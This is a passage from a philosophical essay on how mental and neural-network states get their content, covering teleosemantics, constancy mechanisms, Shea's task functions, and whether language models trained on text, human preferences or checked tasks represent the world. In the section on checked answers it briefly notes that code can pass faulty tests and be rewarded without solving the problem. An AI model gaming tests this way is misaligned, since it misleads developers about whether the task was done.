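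The situation is different for an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one produces the same internal state, *R*, which makes the rat flee. It would be arbitrary to say that *R* is about the sight or about the sound, since either produces it, whereas the snake is common to both routes.

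As with the monkey's three cues, someone can reply that *R* means *snake-like sight or snake-like sound*. Dretske answered that some animals keep learning. If the rat comes to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, that smell will also produce *R*, and other signs may later do the same. The list of stimuli that produce *R* is finite at any moment, but it changes as the rat learns. If *R* has a content that stays the same throughout, that content has to be the snake.

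A critic could object that *R*'s content changes, so that *R* means one list of stimuli on Monday and a longer one on Friday. Garson's reply draws on teleosemantics, the family of theories that ground content in functions acquired through selection or learning. The rat's species has a mechanism whose function is to produce *R* in response to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits, not in response to any particular list. If function determines content, no list is the content of *R*, even in one rat at one moment.

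The reply will not persuade anyone who rejects teleosemantics. A defender of proximal content could also say that *R* means "whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits", which is itself a description of inputs. The best response is probably that this description does not explain why learning recruits rattling and not birdsong, since we have to mention snakes to explain that.

### Constancy mechanisms

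In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argued that a sensory state represents something if and only if it comes from a constancy mechanism, a process that gives the same response to the same property in the world even though the sensory input varies. For example, the shape a square table projects onto your retina changes as you walk around it, but you still see the table as square.

Each retinal image could have come from tables of many different shapes. According to Burge, the visual system settles on one shape because its processing fits regularities in the normal environment, such as tables rarely changing shape while people walk past them. He considers these regularities laws about how the system transforms its input, not rules that anyone applies, even unconsciously. A perceptual error occurs when conditions are unusual and the normal cause of the input is absent.

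Burge does not think that biological function alone can give a state this kind of accuracy. A fast, inaccurate system may help an animal survive where a slow, accurate one could get it killed. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, explains that Burge therefore needs separate evidence that perception has the function of representing the world accurately, and that he takes constancies to be this evidence. This evidence is disputable because Knoll's water tubes achieve colour constancy in a way we can explain without content.

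Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, combined constancy with the teleosemantics that Burge rejects. He started from Karen Neander's theory that a perceptual state represents whatever the mechanism producing it has the function of responding to. Neander accepted that natural selection favoured toads' visual systems for responding to certain patterns of light as well as to worms, because they respond to worms by responding to light. To exclude the light as content, she pointed out that the retinal pattern carries information about the worm but the worm carries none about the retinal pattern. She held that when information runs in only one direction, the more distant item is the content.

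Schulte argued that Neander's rule can make perceptual states represent hidden features, although Neander wanted them to represent only visible ones. Suppose that insects turn red when they eat potassium, and that toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. Redness then carries information about potassium, so the rule would imply that the toad's state represents the potassium inside the insect.

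Schulte's own solution uses the fact that toads respond to the real size of objects. The same cells fire at an object one centimetre high whether it is far away and takes up 2 degrees of the toad's view or very close and takes up 32. No single retinal pattern is present in all the normal cases, so the object is the only external cause they share, unless a long disjunction of retinal patterns also counts. To exclude the disjunction, Schulte requires the content to be the most natural of the common causes, meaning the least disjunctive. To deal with the potassium, he adds that the content must also be the most immediate of these causes.

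Garson thinks this is a narrower version of Dretske's answer. A constancy mechanism is one way for many inputs to produce one state, but Schulte's argument for it works equally well for a rat that combines sight and sound. Garson considers the possible reply that Schulte is only trying to explain perception, but he prefers the more general theory. He also calls the requirement of naturalness ad hoc, whereas Dretske only had to observe that some animals go on learning. He thinks the dispute about potassium is over which property of the insect the toad represents, so a solution to the distality problem need not settle it.

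### What stays the same in the input

Schulte assumes that nothing in the input stays the same when a constancy mechanism is working. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, shows that this can be false, because a visual system can keep its response constant by responding to a relation between parts of the input that does not change when the lighting does.

In his example, a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it stands next to a grey one that reflects half. The visual system follows the simple rule that the region sending the most light to the eye looks white.

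| Lighting | Light from the white surface | Light from the grey surface | What looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, strength 6 | 6 | 3 | The white surface |
| Even, strength 3 | 3 | 1.5 | The white surface |
| 3 on the white, 9 on the grey | 3 | 4.5 | The grey surface |

When the light dims evenly by half, half as much light reaches the eye from the white surface, but the surface still looks white, so the system has colour constancy. In the input, the surface's region is still the brightest in view, as it is every time the system gets the colour right. If evolution gave the system the function of responding to white surfaces, it seems equally to have given it the function of responding to the brightest region. Real vision is much more complicated, but Balthazar points out that many models of colour constancy also extract some summary of the input and use it to estimate the surface's colour.

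Schulte could reply that being white is more natural than being the brightest region, because a region is the brightest only in relation to others. Balthazar answers that the physical causes of colour are relational too. An electron in the surface absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's orbital and a vacant higher one. One could instead appeal to the surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light. But very different physical structures can produce the same disposition, and philosophers disagree about whether such properties are natural.

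The chemistry seems to me the less important part of this argument. Any process that responds to its input in a fixed way responds to some property of that input, even if we can only describe the property as "whatever produces this response". In the snake example, the property is the presence of at least two cues. Constancy therefore makes the proximal interpretation more complicated but doesn't rule it out.

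Balthazar also describes a population whose visual system could cope with changes in lighting but whose ancestors always lived under the same light. Since the same proximal input accompanied the same surface throughout their evolution, that history gives no reason to prefer the surface over the input as the content. On Schulte's theory, it matters whether the system used its constancy while acquiring its function, not only whether it has the ability now.

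### Whether constancy amounts to representation

In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that constancy is not enough for representation. Burge distinguishes perception from mere sensory responses, which he does not regard as representations. Shivering, one such response, has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped. It can occur when the temperature hasn't dropped, so it can go wrong just as a constancy mechanism can. Burge thinks a constancy mechanism does more because it separates the way things are from the way they appear. Adams and Maher reply that it only separates two real things, such as a table and its retinal image, and they see no reason why responding to the more distant one should turn a response into a representation.

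Adams and Maher also argue that a system is answerable for its errors only if it can do something about them. A window that ought to be shut can't shut itself, so someone else has to hold it to that standard. Constancy mechanisms often misjudge size in predictable ways and can't correct themselves. Adams and Maher conclude that these mechanisms represent at most derivatively, unless they belong to a larger system that can respond to mistakes. They suggest that vervet monkeys may have such a system, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls.

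Springle uses the same kind of misjudgement to question whether accuracy is the function of constancy mechanisms at all. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange cords on a table so that they looked parallel. They set the cords further apart with distance, which suggests that perceived space shrinks with distance. Later studies found that distant objects usually look a little smaller than they are. People's answers also depend on whether the experimenter asks how big an object looks or how big it is.

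These results count against the idea that vision aims at perfect accuracy. They are weaker evidence against the claim that visual states have distal content, since people still report sizes close to the object's real size. Adams and Maher's first argument doesn't refute this claim either. They accept that constancy mechanisms have the function of indicating distal things, and deny only that this makes them representations. Someone who already has a good reason to attribute content to a state can still use constancy as evidence of what that content is.

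### Success at a task

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, begins with what a system achieves. He calls an outcome a task function if the system produces it reliably from different starting points and in different conditions, and if the outcome's past effects help to explain why the system produces it now. Those effects may have worked through natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's survival. Catching flies, for example, is a task function of a frog. Shea also allows for task functions based on a designer's intentions.

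For states that work by correlation, Shea holds that a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an unmediated part in explaining how the system performs its task functions. For example, before a frog strikes, it goes into a state that correlates with a pattern on its retina and, less closely, with a fly at a certain place. The correlation with the fly directly helps to explain how the frog catches flies, whereas the correlation with the retinal pattern helps only if we add that such patterns correlate with flies. So on Shea's account the state represents the fly, even though it correlates more closely with the retinal pattern.

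Most systems contain many states, and Shea wants each to have a content that fits its part in the process. He describes a toy robot that moves along a line to reach a power source. One component, *r*, correlates with the robot's position, and another, *t*, with the position of the power source. Two further components correlate with the distance still to go and with the robot's velocity:

$$\delta = t - r, \qquad a = f(\delta)$$

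If the robot is at 2 and the power source is at 7, *δ* is 5, and the robot moves toward the source. Suppose light falls on the bench from one end, so that *r* also correlates with brightness. If we explained the robot's success by brightness, we would also have to say that brightness varies with position, so position is the better candidate for what *r* represents.

To go with the definition, Shea offers a practical test in which we consider, for each candidate, what would happen if the state's correlation with it became stronger or weaker. The best candidate is the one for which strengthening helps the system most and weakening harms it most. We can apply this to the monkey if we assume that its task is to leap when there is a snake and stay put otherwise. With one cue, it does the right thing 90 per cent of the time. *S* already matches the cue perfectly, so that correlation can't be improved,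 but a perfect match with the snake would raise the monkey's success to 100 per cent. With three cues, a perfect match with the snake would raise its success from 97.2 to 100 per cent. The test therefore favours the snake in both cases, whereas mutual information favoured the cues.

The test is fallible, and Shea limits it to natural properties. Otherwise it would select an artificial condition, such as *there is a snake and nothing else is about to go wrong*. The test can also end in a tie. Shea considers ALCOVE, a neural network model that John Kruschke published in 1992, and imagines it trained to sort objects into two boxes by category. Each unit in its middle layer responds to one particular object. The unit's activity correlates most strongly with activity in the input layer, then with the object's identity, and then with its category. Strengthening the correlation with identity would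 improve the sorting as much as strengthening the correlation with category. Shea chooses identity because it better explains how the network gets from features to a category. If the middle layer already represented the category, there would be nothing left to compute in the last step.

Even then, some contents remain vague. The frog's state could be about flies or about nutritious flying objects, and Shea sees no fact that would decide between them. He thinks a state's content can be more precise if the system has used the state successfully in a wider range of situations.

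### Objections to Shea's account

If content depends on history, an exact copy of an animal, formed by chance, would have no contents at first. Philosophers call this the swampman problem, after an imaginary man created by lightning in a swamp. Shea accepts the result for simple systems. He compares two chance creations, one that reliably catches moving objects and another that reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Without a history, he argues, nothing makes a catch a success for one and a failure for the other, so there is no success for content to explain. Such a system would soon acquire contents by learning. Shea leaves open whether a conscious human copy would have them from the start.

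Paul Pietroski used imaginary creatures called kimus to raise a different difficulty. Kimus climb hills at dusk because they are attracted to the red sun, and this keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valleys. It seems odd to say that a kimu's state is about snorfs when no living kimu has met one. On Shea's account, a state can represent something that has never caused it, and he accepts that the kimu's state would be about the direction free of snorfs if kimus are as simple as the systems he discusses. He gives little weight to intuitions about such cases.

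Burge's objection that usefulness is not accuracy also applies to Shea. Shea can partly answer it because he does not require a strong correlation. A monkey that leaps away from ten ropes for every snake may still have an internal state about snakes, in which case most of its alarms are false but useful. Burge could reply that Shea still explains accuracy in terms of usefulness.

Information still seems to have an important role once function determines how distant the content is, though Artiga and Sebastián suspect it may not. The toy robot's function is to reach the power source, but this alone does not determine which component represents the robot's own position and which represents the distance to go. That depends on what each component correlates with.

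### What to look for in a network

A network that brakes a car for pedestrians, using a camera and radar, might contain a unit that becomes active when someone is in the road. An investigator following the statistical proposal would measure how closely the unit's activity depends on pedestrians and on features of the input. It will always depend most closely on some combination of pixels and radar readings, because the input and the weights determine it. The comparison is still worth making for simple features. If a strong radar echo alone predicts the unit's activity perfectly, there is little reason to look further.

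To apply Dretske's answer, the investigator can check whether the unit still responds to a pedestrian when the camera or the radar is off, and whether it comes to respond to a new source, such as a microphone, after further training. Having several routes from pedestrian to unit is not enough without learning, because a network with fixed weights and a limit on the size of its input has a finite list of inputs that activate the unit, even if nobody could write the list down. With a language model, the investigator could study how new cues came to affect a state during training, or whether the model can pick up a new cue from the prompt.

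An investigator would test for constancy by keeping the pedestrian the same while changing the distance, light and clothes, and then replacing the pedestrian with a life-size photograph. The equivalent test for a language model is to change the wording of a prompt while keeping the situation it describes the same. Balthazar's argument adds a search for any simple feature that all the successful images share, followed by a test on images that contain only the feature or only the pedestrian. It also makes the training data relevant, since a network that only ever saw pedestrians in daylight had no occasion to use constancy under other lighting. Adams and Maher would also want to know whether the system can detect and correct its own mistakes.

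On Shea's account, the investigator has to find out what training rewarded. If the network learned by driving and was penalised for collisions, the unit's correlation with pedestrians explains the network's success most directly. If the network learned only to match labels that people had put on photographs, the unit's correlation with those labels might explain that success more directly, particularly where people labelled posters as pedestrians. A language model succeeds in training by predicting the next token, so on this account its states can have content about the world only if their correlations with things beyond the text directly help to explain that success.

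## Deciding whether training on text can give content about the world

A language model trained only on text is connected to the world only through what people have written. The best-known argument that such a model can represent nothing but text is a thought experiment from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, and its answers seem sensible. But the octopus has never encountered a coconut and has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts. A model that receives only words and their statistical relations seems to be in the same position. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large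 Language Models?*, uses the thought experiment to set out the main challenge to claims that these models represent the world.

Bender and Koller asked whether models understand language. Whether the sentences a model produces mean anything is a separate question. Those sentences might have meaning even if none of the model's internal states do, because the words already have meanings in a public language. Jumbly Grindrod defends this view in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), and Steffen Koch has argued that a name in a model's output can refer through the chain of earlier uses that leads back to the name's bearer. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues instead that one expression can have many meanings, that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can select among them, and that models have no such attitudes. Another version, *The Outputs of Large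 Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), adds that a model learns which token sequences follow which without knowing that some are questions and others answers. This last claim partly depends on what a model's internal states are about, so the debate over outputs can't settle what those states are about.

### Two conditions for referential grounding

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own, not only the meanings people give them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, asks the same question about the lists of numbers inside a language model. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. The other four are links between words and perception or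 movement, links between words and other words, shared understanding between speakers, and links to a store of knowledge. A dictionary relates words to one another without connecting any of them to the world, and people can think about quarks without ever perceiving one. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think only referential grounding would solve Harnad's problem. They do not claim that a model with referential grounding would have a mind or understand language.

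One proposal sets two conditions for referential grounding. The state has to carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes. It must also have been selected, through evolution, learning or training, because carrying that information helped the system. The second condition comes from teleosemantics and is supposed to explain how the state can be wrong. A state whose function is to carry information about coconuts can fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump.

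Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet. Coconuts affect what islanders experience, which affects what they write, which affects a model trained on their messages. People also rely on such chains when they learn about ancient cities from books. Grindrod agrees that the indirectness is no obstacle. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), direct perception may be only one of several ways to achieve reference. Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), use probe results as evidence that activations carry information about the world.

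Williams argues that the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby, because people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. But a model's state could still carry information about coconuts, because what many texts say about them depends on what coconuts are like, for instance that they grow on palms, even if no writer had a coconut to hand. The harder question is whether training gives the state the function of carrying this information.

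### What predicting text selects for

Word2Vec, a program that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, is a simple first case. It produces word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that Barenholtz compared with Llama's activations. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk at Umeå University, Fintan Mallory applied teleosemantics to Word2Vec. On his analysis, the embeddings represent the contexts in which people use words.

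The mathematics of Word2Vec makes this plausible. In one common version, the program receives pairs of words and has to tell pairs that occurred near each other from pairs made at random. It gives each word *w* a list of numbers **v** and each neighbouring word *c* a list **u**, and bases its answer on their product. If there are *k* random pairs for every real one, the ideal value is

$$\mathbf{v}_w \cdot \mathbf{u}_c = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)} - \log k$$

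The fraction is how many times more often than chance the two words occur together. If "Lisbon" and "Atlantic" occur together 20 times more often than chance and *k* is 5, the ideal product is log 4, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the numbers to bring the products closer to these values. The same numbers would be equally good if Lisbon were an invented city that people wrote about in the same way.

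Language models also learn by predicting words, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same conclusion need not follow. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it might serve by doing so. Their argument that pre-training alone can sometimes give states a function involving the world has four steps:

1. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations.
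2. A network could memorise the descriptions, or it could work out what situation a text describes and predict the next words from that.
3. Working out the situation takes far fewer weights, so training favours states that track it.
4. States that persist because they track the situation have the function of tracking it.

The training score rewards efficiency of this kind. An ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to store a token to which the model gave probability *p*, so it needs 3 bits if *p* is 1/8. Lowering the score therefore also reduces the number of bits needed to store the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, whose internal states encode the board and affect its predictions. They expect world-involving functions to arise from ordinary text only in limited domains, because most writing does not follow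 rules as strict as those of a game.

Eyes may be another example. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model feature that activates on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in the smiley ":)", and on code that draws eyes. These strings share no obvious sequence of characters, so the feature is hard to classify by its input. It might still depend on the text that usually surrounds these strings, since people discuss smileys and label drawings.

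The weak point in the four steps is the assumption that the situation itself is worth tracking. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) asks whether training selects for tracking the world or only for the distinctions that help with prediction. If two situations always lead people to write the same words, a network can treat them alike without predicting any worse.

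Consider again the small island that an old atlas placed 300 kilometres too far east. Suppose that everything people write about it depends on where they believe it is. Let *T* be the text, *B* the position the writers believe in, and *W* the true position. If a network already tracks *B*, tracking *W* as well does not improve its predictions:

$$H(T \mid B) - H(T \mid B, W) = 0$$

*H* is the average uncertainty that remains about the text once we know what is to the right of the bar. The writers' belief stands between the island and the text, as the retinal pattern stood between the snake and *S*.

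But facts can affect a text without anyone believing them. Suppose that sailors who trust the atlas also record how long their voyages took. At 12 kilometres an hour, ships from a port to the west reach the island about 25 hours sooner than the atlas implies, and ships from a port to the east about 25 hours later. A network that had to predict the recorded times from a dozen ports would do best with a state that matched the island's true position, although no writer believes the island is there. The quantity in the equation would then be greater than zero. This is the best case I can construct for content about the world from prediction alone. It resembles Dretske's argument about the kangaroo rat, since records of many kinds have one thing in common. Whether any large model has such a state is an empirical question.

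A defender of the octopus argument can reply that the network still needs only the logs. Natural selection favoured frogs for leaving descendants, but their states can be about flies because frogs have to eat flies to leave descendants. The network has no such need for the island. If the island sank but the logs survived, the network's predictions would be as good as before. On a theory like Shea's, on which content depends on the correlation that most directly explains success, this counts strongly against the claim that the network's states are about the island.

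*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from teleosemantics, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, but holds that current models have serious difficulty meeting the condition on selection history. It accordingly concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics.

### When a structural correspondence counts

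Some researchers have tried to answer the octopus argument by appealing to structural correspondence instead of causes, much as Ramsey did for the marks that mirror Alice's family tree. The standard example of structural correspondence is a group of cells in a rat's hippocampus, each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and several models of route planning use this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal.

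Language models contain many such correspondences. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts containing colour terms and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models had learned only from text.

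Williams argues that finding a correspondence isn't enough to show representation, because correspondences are easy to find. We can pair any three pebbles of different sizes with any three cities at different latitudes, matching the largest pebble to the northernmost city and so on down. "Larger than" among the pebbles then mirrors "north of" among the cities, but the pebbles don't represent the cities.

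In a network, the prompt "Lisbon" determines which activations go with Lisbon, so we are less free to choose the pairs. A probe that also works on places left out of its training is therefore good evidence that the match is not a coincidence. But it does not rule out another explanation, which Williams considers more troublesome, that the match with the world is a side effect of a match with word use. The way people use colour words mirrors the similarities among colours, so if a model used only the match between its states and word use, its states would also match the colours.

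He therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Second, the system's success must depend on how well its states match what they supposedly represent. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

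Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in work by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They asked language models about capital cities and found that certain layers added a list of numbers to the activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list while the model was processing other countries moved the output towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams suggests that such a model may be using the relation between countries and capitals in its activation space, though he says this goes beyond what the experiment showed.

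It is harder to show that success depends on the world, because we can describe the model's task in two ways. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at what stabilised the model's behaviour, as Shea does for animals. Pre-training rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true, so a model with no further training has the task of predicting text. Even so, he thinks such a model could represent facts about the world as an intermediate step. Given a text by someone bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then alter them to produce the writer's likely mistakes. It could equally go straight from country names to the cities people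 usually mention with them.

Williams proposes an experiment to tell these mechanisms apart. Sydney and Lagos probably appear more often with "Australia" and "Nigeria" than the capitals do, so the real relation between countries and capitals differs from the statistical one. An experimenter could alter a layer's activations to match the real relation more closely, then to match the statistical relation more closely, and see which change improves performance more. The measure of performance is the probability of the correct next token if the model has only been pre-trained, or the accuracy of its answers if it has been trained further to give true ones.

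Yida Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They used probes to find the directions that encode latitude and longitude in two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and pushed the activations for each city towards or away from its real coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that Chen's group scored the models on whether their answers were true, although both had learned only to predict text. The group also did not try the rival intervention on word statistics, so their result shows that the directions affect the models' answers, but not whether they represent locations or word statistics.

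### Training on human preferences

After pre-training, developers usually train a chatbot to give answers that people prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this stage. They imagine that judges see two answers to each question and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then train the model on the choices, for instance with a method called direct preference optimisation, which reduces

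$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

Here *y*⁺ is the answer that the judges preferred and *y*⁻ is the one they rejected. The model now assigns probability *π* to an answer, and before this training it assigned *π*₀. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the training penalises departures from the earlier model. The score falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

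According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, internal states that help the model give true answers survive this training because they carry information about the world. Those states then have the function of carrying that information, at least on the subjects the judges' choices covered. The model can still make mistakes, since a state may not always fulfil its function. Williams takes a similar view of the task of a model trained this way, arguing that the training discourages false answers because they are false, whereas pre-training cannot detect that they are false.

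The ICML paper holds instead that this training redirects the model's states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of outputs. The formula above gives this some support, because it contains no term for truth. Truth affects training only through the judges' choice of *y*⁺. If the judges all believe the atlas, training rewards the atlas's mistakes just as it rewards true answers.

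Suppose an atlas records where people believe 100 islands are, and it is wrong about five of them. The table compares a network whose states match the atlas with one whose states match the true positions, and counts the islands for which training would reward each network.

| What training rewards | States match the atlas | States match the true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting writers who copy the atlas | 100 | 95 |
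| Pleasing judges who trust the atlas | 100 | 95 |
| Pleasing judges who consult a satellite survey | 95 | 100 |
| Reaching the islands by ship | 95 | 100 |

This is a version of Shea's practical test, and its result depends on the judges. Judges who rely on common opinion reinforce states that match it. The case that the model's states are about the world is stronger if the judges check answers against the world. So neither side can draw a conclusion about preference training in general without knowing how the judges made their decisions.

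Someone who favours the ICML paper's view could reply that the survey only changes what the judges believe. A network that matched their new beliefs would also score 100, and those beliefs affect the training more directly than the islands do. But if the network's states were about the beliefs just because the beliefs come between the islands and the training, then what a rat learns about where food is would be about the reward signals in its brain, since it learns through them. Few people would accept that. The reply is stronger where the judges are wrong, because their beliefs explain all the rewards and the facts explain only some of them.

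Developers might also say that they asked the judges to look for true answers. Shea allows a designer's intentions to determine what counts as success, so on his account this could be enough. Appealing to intentions is less helpful to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who want to show that a model's states have contents independent of the meanings people project onto them. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its developers construct. He is asking what the whole model stands for, as one might ask of a scientific model, so his conclusion does not rule out states within it that are about islands.

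Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could already read locations from the internal states of models that had learned only to predict text. Later training might give such a state a new content even while leaving it almost unchanged. This may seem odd, but biologists accept a similar change of function in feathers, which may first have spread because they kept animals warm and later because they helped them fly. For a network, an investigator would have to show that later training preserved or strengthened the state because it helped the model give true answers, not merely that the state survived.

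### Checked answers, tools and actions

Developers now train many models on tasks where a program, rather than a reader, checks the result, such as mathematical problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. Whether code passes depends on what happens when a computer runs it, so this training can give a model's states the function of tracking what the code will do. Those states would then have content about something beyond the tokens in the prompt. That content may be narrower than the developers intended, because code can pass faulty tests and be rewarded without solving the problem, just as judges who trust the atlas reward its errors. Success at programming also does not give the model's state for Lisbon any new function.

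Tools affect the other condition, the causal connection. If a model can search the web, a report that Poland's capital has moved to Kraków can change its activations and its answer to the same question. But the text it retrieves still comes from people, and a search tool added after training did not help select the model's states. The case for a function is stronger if developers trained the model to search and rewarded answers that turned out to be correct.

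Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly deny that a camera or a body is enough. A model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels unless it has the right learning history. Connecting a language model to a robot does not help either if the model only translates requests into commands and a separate system moves the robot. They see more promise in recent models that learn from images, language, bodily states and actions together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. They argue that at least some states in these models persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a certain result in the world.

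How far this is true depends on how the developers score the actions. If they reward a robot for picking up a cup, the cup's position directly helps explain the reward. If they reward it for copying recorded movements, the score measures how well it predicts the demonstrator. The worry about predicting text then also applies, but less strongly, because a demonstrator's hand usually has to go where the cup is, while a writer can describe an island without going near it.

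It is also unclear which part of a tool-using system has the content. The assistant that discovers the move to Kraków may consist of a language model, a search program and a file of notes. The model's weights still make "Warsaw" the more likely answer, while the notes contain "Kraków". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire contents through different histories, so an investigator should say whether a claim concerns the model, one of its states or the whole assistant.

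They also warn that a network's contents may not correspond to human concepts. The network that predicts voyage times might have a state that tracks an island's sailing time from each port, which depends on winds and currents as well as distance. A probe for latitude and longitude would fit this state fairly well, but a researcher who labelled it "location" would be wrong about its content, even though the state was about the sea rather than the logs.

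## Cognitive integration as a criterion

Training history is relevant to what a network's states are about, but it is often hard to reconstruct, and people who agree on the history can still disagree about what it shows. Cognitive integration depends instead on how many of a system's processes can currently use a state and how many kinds of evidence can revise it. Philosophers first used the idea to distinguish beliefs from the mental machinery that produces them, and only later to decide when an explanation needs to appeal to content. A test that works for beliefs may not work for content in general.

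### Beliefs and the states behind them

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called states "subdoxastic" if they help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In one of Stich's examples, the vision scientist Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, people saw that part in front of the other dots or behind them, but they couldn't say why. Their visual systems must have registered the difference between the two images, but the people had no belief about that difference and believed only that some dots looked nearer.

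Stich identified two properties that beliefs usually have and these states lack. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief, given suitable others, can help a person reach almost any further belief. A stored rule of grammar can't do this. Suppose a linguist's language system contains rule R, and she believes that if English has rule R, her rival's theory is false. She won't draw that conclusion, because the stored rule doesn't combine with her belief, and she may even argue in print that English has no such rule.

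Awareness is a less reliable sign of belief than integration with other beliefs. In an experiment by E. H. Hess, men found a girl more attractive in a photograph in which he had enlarged her pupils, but couldn't say what the difference was. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, so the information wasn't wholly inaccessible. Stich was still reluctant to say that they had believed anything about her pupils, because the state that registered pupil size was isolated from their beliefs. Integration is a convenient criterion for research on networks because researchers can test what a network's states combine with without deciding whether the network is conscious.

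Human beliefs don't meet the standard perfectly either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that when people's behaviour conflicts with what they say, the states behind their words are less sophisticated than they seem and the states behind their actions are more sophisticated. Integration is therefore a matter of degree. Stich also describes some subdoxastic states as storing information about grammar and others as representing features of the retinal image. For him, integration separates beliefs from other representations, so a state that lacks it can still have content.

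The philosopher Gareth Evans made two related points in the early 1980s. One was that a belief can serve many projects. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food avoids it, whereas a person who believes that the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn the family or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else the person believes and wants. The other was his generality constraint, which says that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they can think about. Someone who can think that Lisbon is wet and that Porto is hilly must be able to think that Lisbon is hilly. The constraint requires thoughts to have reusable parts, but it doesn't specify what evidence could change those thoughts.

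The term "isotropic" comes from Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where it describes how scientists confirm hypotheses. A fact from any field might be relevant to a hypothesis in any other, so botany could bear on astronomy if someone found a connection. Fodor thought that people form ordinary beliefs in the same way, but that perceptual systems don't work this way.

In work published in 1995 and 1998, José Luis Bermúdez listed cognitive integration as one of four marks of a representational state. The other three are that the state helps explain behaviour where no law connects the sensory input to the response, that its parts can also be parts of other representational states, and that it can misrepresent. Bermúdez wanted to allow for content in infants and animals that have no concepts, so he could not demand as much as Evans did. He also treats integration and the absence of a law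 from input to response as separate marks. Knoll connects them, since on Knoll's account no one can find such a law because the state is open to revision.

### Why open-ended revision calls for content

Knoll illustrates his argument with a walker lost in a forest who believes she is heading north. He describes three of the many things that could change her mind.

| What she notices | What she already believes | What follows about her heading |
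|---|---|---|
| Moss on the left side of the trees | Moss grows on the north side | She is heading east |
| The North Star straight ahead | The North Star is in the north | She is heading north, as she thought |
| A compass needle pointing to her right | Compass needles point north | She is heading west, or the compass is broken |

The light from the moss, the star and the compass has no common feature that would explain its effect on her belief about her heading, and the list of such cues could go on indefinitely. An investigator therefore can't type the belief by its proximal causes. Typing it by computational role doesn't seem to work either. The moss and the compass affect her belief through different sets of states, and a second walker who knows nothing about moss has different connections between her states. If a state's role includes all its connections, the two walkers have no state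 with the same role. Yet each will revise her belief about her heading when she learns something that conflicts with it. Knoll concludes that we need content to state this generalisation.

He compares this with the step from physics to computation. Investigators group physically different states into one type when the states play the same computational role. Similarly, he thinks content lets investigators group states with different computational roles into one type.

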